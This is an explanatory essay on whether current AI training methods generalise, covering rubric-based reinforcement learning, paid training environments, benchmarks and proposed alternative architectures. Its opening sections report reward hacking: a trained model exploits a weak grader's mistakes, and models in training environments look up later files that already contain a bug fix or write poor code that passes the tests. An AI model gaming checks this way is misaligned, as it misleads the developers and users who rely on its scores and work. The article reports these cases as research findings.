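No program can check medical advice, but a doctor can list what a good answer should contain. Developers turn such lists into rubrics, with a set of criteria for each question, and have a second model decide which criteria an answer meets. In the usual version, the reward is

reward = Σ w(k)·g(k) / Σ w(k)

where w(k) is the weight of criterion k, and g(k) is 1 if the grader accepts that the answer meets it and 0 if not.

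A model can raise this reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong grader. Every 25 training steps, they used three frontier models to recheck the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied. With the weak grader, all three models rejected 39 per cent of the new medical credits at first and 65 per cent by the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The weak grader often gave credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, or for a claim that the answer only implied.

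The strong grader didn't make the answers better overall. When the three frontier models compared medical answers, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions if they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent if they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. This evidence is limited because models, not doctors, made the overall comparison, and each setup had only one training run.

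*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up points. Suppose a rubric for chest pain gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of five pieces of general advice. An answer that gives all the advice but doesn't mention an ambulance earns 10 of the 15 points, while one that says only "call an ambulance" earns 5. In a real example from the study, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The paper proposes grouping the criteria into a few broader dimensions before combining them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead scores each round on a random selection of the criteria, so that the target keeps changing.

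### Simulated workplaces and the supply of tasks

Developers also build training environments, which are working copies of the software people use in their jobs. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about this market for an Epoch AI newsletter. In a copy of Excel, for example, a model might build a table of revenue by region, and a program compares the result with a reference. Demand is growing for longer tasks that involve several programs. These environments let a model practise acting and correcting itself, which a question with one final answer doesn't allow.

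They also give the model more ways to cheat. A model asked to repair a bug may search the project's files for a later version that already contains the fix. The interviewees said that resistance to such tricks was the most important quality of an environment and took many rounds of revision to achieve. A model that doesn't cheat may still write badly designed code that passes every test. One researcher complained that many suppliers sell copies of websites with too many bugs to be useful.

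Tasks also become less useful as a model improves, so it needs new, harder ones. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so several buyers want a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reaches about 70 per cent. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out that the few hundred hand-written tasks in a typical benchmark are enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

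Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a good copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that computation adds $480 each time a task is used, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. If a task is used five times over its lifetime, that comes to $2,400. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading customers that buying cheap tasks wastes money overall.

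Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, and using them would cost another $1.2 billion by Mechanize's estimate. OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, so the leading companies could afford many more tasks. The interviewees described quality control as the bottleneck. They said that finding experts to write tasks was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard.

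### Professional work with no answer key

If gains were limited to tasks with checkable answers, scores on professional work should have stalled. In GDPval, an OpenAI test, models produce documents and other work from 44 occupations. In September 2025, reviewers rated the work of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than a human expert's in 47.6 per cent of cases, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

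Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks and rates models by blind comparison of their work. One task is to draw a stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone and loudspeaker goes. Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has 1,730 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) has 1,866. By the formula used for Arena scores, the newer model's work would win about 69 per cent of comparisons between the two.

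Such progress doesn't prove that gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work, because companies now buy training tasks that closely resemble office work. GPT-6 Astra's results are more informative because its gains were uneven. Artificial Analysis reported in September that it scored 59 per cent on Terminal-Bench, where programs check the results, up from its predecessor's 40 per cent, but scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor on an earlier version of GDPval-AA. It used only 24 turns per task, compared with its predecessor's 45, so it may have stopped too early on work it could do. On a test of office projects that would take people several weeks, it gained about 90 points, with better analysis but worse presentation.

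Rubrics can be misleading in evaluation as well as in training. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark whose current version gives no credit to work that meets every rubric criterion but contains a serious false statement.

### Will broader training produce general skill?

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why companies pay for environments that teach models to use Slack if models can already learn as they work. He also relayed an objection he associates with the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, that a system with a human-like ability to learn wouldn't need special training first for Excel and then for PowerPoint.

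Amodei replied that reinforcement learning is repeating the history of pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and didn't generalise well. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as roughly estimating house prices from a list of examples. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics competitions, moved on to programming and is now spreading to many other tasks. Amodei expects the same result, and says the training environments are meant to produce general skill, not to cover every skill separately. He said that models already generalise substantially from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, but gave no measurements. His remaining doubt is about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

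The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* takes a position between the two, arguing that skills learned on checkable tasks often carry over to other work, though they are less effective there. It also argues that more work is checkable than it seems, because large tasks contain parts that a program can check. For instance, a program could check whether a novel's dates are consistent, even though nobody can mark the whole novel right or wrong. The controlled experiments fit this view better than either of the stronger ones, at least for small models.

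Amodei's prediction depends on training across many types of work. Cheng and colleagues' second Qwen model, which was trained on programming as well as mathematics, provides a small test of it. On the 11 tests outside those two fields, it scored higher than the mathematics-only model on eight and lower on three. On planning, for example, it scored 72.1 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for the mathematics-only model. But it still scored below the base model on five of the 11, and some of these differences may be noise. A stronger test would keep one whole type of work out of training, add other types one at a time, and check whether the score on the excluded type keeps rising.

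## What do advocates of a new architecture say is missing, and what have they shown?

Several prominent researchers see the need to train models field by field as a sign that something is missing, and some have founded companies to look for it. They disagree about what is missing, and what they call a new architecture is often a new training method.

### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that has raised $3 billion. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this their most fundamental problem. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He and Patel both expected a student who does very well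 after only 100 hours of practice to have a better career.

A child hears roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 330,000 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, which learns far more facts than any 13-year-old and can't touch things or try them out. Sutskever grants that a teenager knows much less than a model, but he thinks teenagers understand what they know more deeply and avoid mistakes that models still make.

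Sutskever suspects that people have a better method of learning than models do, and that evolution explains only part of the child's advantage. He finds it plausible that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. His argument is reasonable, though mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as judging quantities.

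Models can also learn quickly after pre-training if the examples are in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra worked out nearly all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning. Slow pre-training can therefore produce a model that learns quickly, at least in small, self-contained games. The experiments on transfer fit Sutskever's view better, because training on mathematics improved conversation much less than training on conversation did.

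Sutskever suspects a fault in training, where companies choose practice tasks with benchmarks in mind, and doesn't blame the transformer in particular. One remedy he discusses is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but a model scored only at the end may take thousands of steps before it learns anything. But he says a value function would only speed up training, and that anything achieved with one is possible without it.

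He believes a deeper principle of learning is missing but declined to describe it, so others can't check whether it needs a different network. He also says neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make the problem harder.

Other kinds of AI also need far more practice than people do, so the cause isn't peculiar to language models. Sutskever estimates that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Waymo's self-driving system, which isn't a language model, has driven more than 200 million miles, or hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, according to the publication Transformer.

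### Learning after release

A language model's parameters normally stop changing when its developer releases it. If a scientist spends a week teaching the model how her laboratory labels samples, its parameters stay the same. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, regards this as a central defect. Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, summarizes Sutton's position as the claim that language models can't learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will remove the need for a new architecture.

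Sutton told Patel that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen as a result, so it has no goal and no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. That is a fair description of pre-training alone, but RLVR rewards right answers. When Patel brought up mathematics, Sutton replied that it is mostly computation, whereas an agent has to learn from experience what its actions do in the physical world.

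Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed accepts pre-training and the training that follows it, and objects only to stopping there. He calls the gap "algorithmic". Updating a whole network on one new example damages what it had already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

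The simplest training rule is

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

where the gradient measures how much a small increase in the weight would raise the error on the new example. Suppose a weight of 0.80 helps the model with French grammar, and an example about laboratory samples gives it a gradient of 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight falls to 0.60, which might damage the model's French. With a step size of 0.001, it falls only to 0.798. Sutton wants the network to learn a separate step size for every weight, so that most weights hardly move. He would also keep adding new units with random weights and let training find out which ones are useful.

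The second idea has some published support. In 2024 Sutton's group at the University of Alberta reported in *Nature* that ordinary networks gradually lost the ability to learn during a long series of image tasks. Accuracy on each new task fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. Continual backprop, a method that regularly replaces a few little-used units, prevented the decline. But these networks were tiny by current standards, and the experiment did not test whether they remembered old tasks. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and hopes to combine the two ideas into a much better method within a couple of years.

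Javed said the new algorithms could work for large language models if developers used them from the start of training, so this proposal doesn't rule out transformers. He attributes the problem to the learning algorithm, not the network's design.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* gives the usual reply, which is that a system can learn continually even if its language model doesn't, because other parts can do the remembering. The simplest substitute is a long context. If an employee reads and writes 20,000 words a day, or about 27,000 tokens, a million-token context would hold about 37 working days of this text. After that, the software has to summarise the record, discard some of it, or save it in files that the model can search.

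Saved notes suit facts and instructions better than skills. Javed mentions people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and take two or three years to learn to walk again by looking at their feet. Reading the instruction "look at your feet" wouldn't replace that practice. Epoch AI found that models struggle to improve at a complex board game over repeated attempts, which also suggests that records of past attempts are an imperfect substitute for practice.

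Some developers do update a model's weights while people are using it. Javed's example is the coding company Cursor, which collects data from many users of its autocomplete model, Tab, and updates the model on the combined batch. The large batch protects what the model already knows, but one user can't teach it something that only she needs.

Nearly all current models have frozen parameters, so this is the best documented of the three gaps. It is less clear how much this limits them. Patel takes the problem seriously, but said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still expects language models to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means the ability to match people at most intellectual work. He thinks the successors those models build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

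### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Apart from his argument about compounding errors, his main reason is that a system needs to predict what its actions will do, and that text is a poor way to learn this.

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that tried to predict every pixel of the next second of video would waste effort on details nobody can predict, such as the flutter of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA predicts a compressed description instead. In the version that includes actions, training reduces

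loss = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

where x is the current scene, a is an action and y is the scene afterwards. The encoder E turns each scene into a list of numbers. The predictor P takes the first list and the action, and guesses the second list. If E gave every scene the same list, the guess would always be right and the system would have learned nothing, so designers have to add a safeguard against this.

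Meta tested the idea on robot arms in 2025 with a 1.2-billion-parameter model called V-JEPA 2. It trained the model on more than a million hours of video, then taught it about actions with less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To move a cup, the system predicts the encoded result of each of many possible movements and makes the one whose result is closest to an encoded picture of the goal. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new surroundings.

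That is impressive after so little robot data, but it falls far short of LeCun's larger aim. His new company, AMI Labs, wants world models that might one day simulate cause and effect beyond the physical world, for example to plan how a business could enter a new market. For now, according to Transformer, simulating actions before taking them works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

Whether language models already have a world model depends partly on the definition. Patel told Sutton that language models have the best world models anyone has built. Sutton answered that they imitate people who have world models, but don't have one themselves. A useful test would be to have a model predict events that nobody has written about. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come close to this, though they are far simpler than a real setting such as a kitchen.

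Video may not be enough either. A chapter of AAAI (2025), a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that a system can't learn how to act just by watching, because it typically learns only correlations unless it can act to test what causes what. The chapter adds that a body is one way to gain this ability, but not strictly the only way.

V-JEPA 2's encoder is a transformer that takes patches of video as input instead of pieces of words. LeCun's proposal changes what the network learns from and what it predicts, so much of the proposal concerns training, even though it is called an architecture.

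### Altman's bet on another architecture

Sam Altman, whose company has invested heavily in transformers, also expects a better architecture. Marcus reports in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that Altman told students in early 2026 he would bet there is "another new architecture to find", as big an improvement over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs. LSTMs are an older kind of recurrent network that transformers replaced in language work. Altman was reportedly answering a question about undervalued areas of research, and he suggested that AI models could now help find the new architecture.

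Marcus reads this as an admission that scaling alone won't lead to AGI. That overstates the remark, because Altman can expect a better design without thinking the present one has stopped improving. At a Stanford student event on 14 February 2026, he said second-year students would graduate into a world with AGI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). In a later talk at the university, he accepted that world models matter for robotics but called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He also said language models "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need good judgement.

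Altman stands to gain financially from confidence in scaling. It is less clear that he gains from predicting a new architecture, but he offered no evidence for that prediction. AI has already contributed to model design in some ways. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, notes that Google's AlphaEvolve system sped up part of Gemini's existing calculations by 23 per cent, which cut training time by 1 per cent. It did not replace Gemini's design.

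### The record of failed "cannot" claims

Defenders of current methods point out that critics have often been wrong about what language models can't do. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models could answer such questions easily. Models also exceeded the supposed 75 per cent ceiling on SWE-bench Verified within weeks.

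This is a good reason to distrust similar claims in the future, especially those based on one example that a current model gets wrong. But solving an example doesn't always refute the argument behind it. LeCun could reply that people had by then written about his table example, so a model could answer it correctly without being able to predict what happens in a less familiar scene.

The systems also changed. Critics who said in 2023 that more pre-training would not produce reliable reasoning may have been right, because the models that later reasoned well had also been trained with reinforcement learning. If a transformer succeeds after a new kind of training, that disproves the prediction that it would fail, but not the prediction that scaling alone wouldn't be enough.

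People also remember the confident predictions that new models disprove, but few keep count of the ones that are still correct. Nobody can calculate how often critics have been wrong without a list of claims recorded in advance. Sutton's complaint about frozen parameters describes how models work, so a higher benchmark score can't disprove it.

### How the alternatives compare with transformers

A new design has to beat a transformer given the same data and amount of computation. Several groups published comparisons in 2025 that come close to this standard. The table uses their own figures.

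| Alternative | Scale of the test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-attention hybrid (Kimi Linear) | 48 billion parameters, 3 billion used per token; 1.4 trillion tokens | Full attention, same training recipe | Higher scores |
| Looped transformer (Ouro) | 2.6 billion parameters; 7.7 trillion tokens | Other developers' models | Level with models of up to 12 billion parameters |
| Diffusion language model | 1.7 billion parameters; 10 billion tokens, used about 150 times | Ordinary model, same data and computation | Higher scores |
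| Weight updates in use (TTT-E2E) | 3 billion parameters; 164 billion tokens | Full attention | Similar benefit from longer text; 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens |
| Joint embedding for images and text (VL-JEPA) | 1.6 billion parameters | Token prediction, same data and image encoder | Higher scores with half the trainable parameters |

Hybrids have advanced furthest. Moonshot AI, which built Kimi Linear, later used linear attention in its much larger Kimi K3. In smaller experiments, Moonshot estimated that its hybrid was about 1.16 times as efficient as full attention, reaching the same loss with about 14 per cent less computation. For the invented model A in the first section, a saving of that size would be worth about 0.6 points. The larger benefit is speed, and Dubach credits hybrids such as Qwen3-Next with three times the throughput.

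The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in most layers of its M1 model but returned to full attention for M2 in October 2025. Its engineers said the hybrid had seemed as good as full attention on standard tests but showed weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. Good results in small tests therefore may not hold in a large model.

Ouro, from a team led by ByteDance, runs the same layers four times for each token. Its 2.6-billion-parameter model needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion, so matching a 12-billion-parameter model saves little computation. The benefit is that it uses less memory. Its developers found that looping didn't help the model store more facts, but did help it combine the facts it had. A different recurrent-depth model, with 3.5 billion parameters, kept improving at some reasoning tasks as it ran more loops, until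 it was using as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model.

A diffusion language model starts with blank positions and fills in many of them at once over several rounds, which can make it very fast. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion wrote nearly 1,500 tokens a second in 2025. It slightly outscored Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on one programming test, but scored 40.4 per cent on a set of hard science questions, compared with 56.5 per cent for Flash-Lite. Google didn't say how much computation either model had used.

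The result in the table bears directly on Sutskever's complaint. The diffusion model kept learning from the same text after an ordinary model had stopped benefiting, probably because it has to fill in different blanks on each pass. Both models were transformers, so changing the training task was enough to get more out of scarce data. Ordinary models generally do better for the same computation when there is plenty of new text, so diffusion would be most useful if text ran short.

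TTT-E2E uses a standard transformer whose attention covers only recent tokens, and keeps training it on the user's text as it processes that text. This stores some of the text's information in the model's weights. TTT-E2E is worse than full attention at retrieving exact details from far back, and it starts afresh with each new text, so it doesn't provide the lasting learning that Sutton wants. Meta's VL-JEPA was better than its token-predicting counterpart at describing and classifying images and video, but those tasks are too narrow to show that it could replace a general language model.

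The largest controlled comparison in the table, Kimi Linear, took roughly 1/380 of the computation DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. These results justify larger tests, but they don't show that any of these designs would beat a transformer at frontier scale. Most of the alternatives keep the transformer and change how developers train or run it.

### What researchers expect

Surveys are often cited as evidence that current methods are near their limit. In the AAAI's March 2025 report, 76 per cent of survey respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

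The survey had 475 respondents, of whom about 20 per cent were students. Of all respondents, 67 per cent were affiliated mainly with academia and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the AGI figure is probably based on far fewer than 475 people. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on AI with a physical body. If the share for AGI was similar, about 150 to 260 people answered. Those who chose the topic may also have had stronger views than the rest.

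The respondents also seem to have been sympathetic to older methods. Of those who answered the question, 62 per cent thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so respondents had seen only the earliest reasoning models.

Survey respondents judged how likely it was that scaling up current approaches, including those other than transformers, would produce AGI. The question did not cover what better training could add. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect models to keep improving at their present rate for years, so the survey does not show that researchers think progress is about to stop. Altman could also consistently expect both AGI within a few years and a new architecture along the way.
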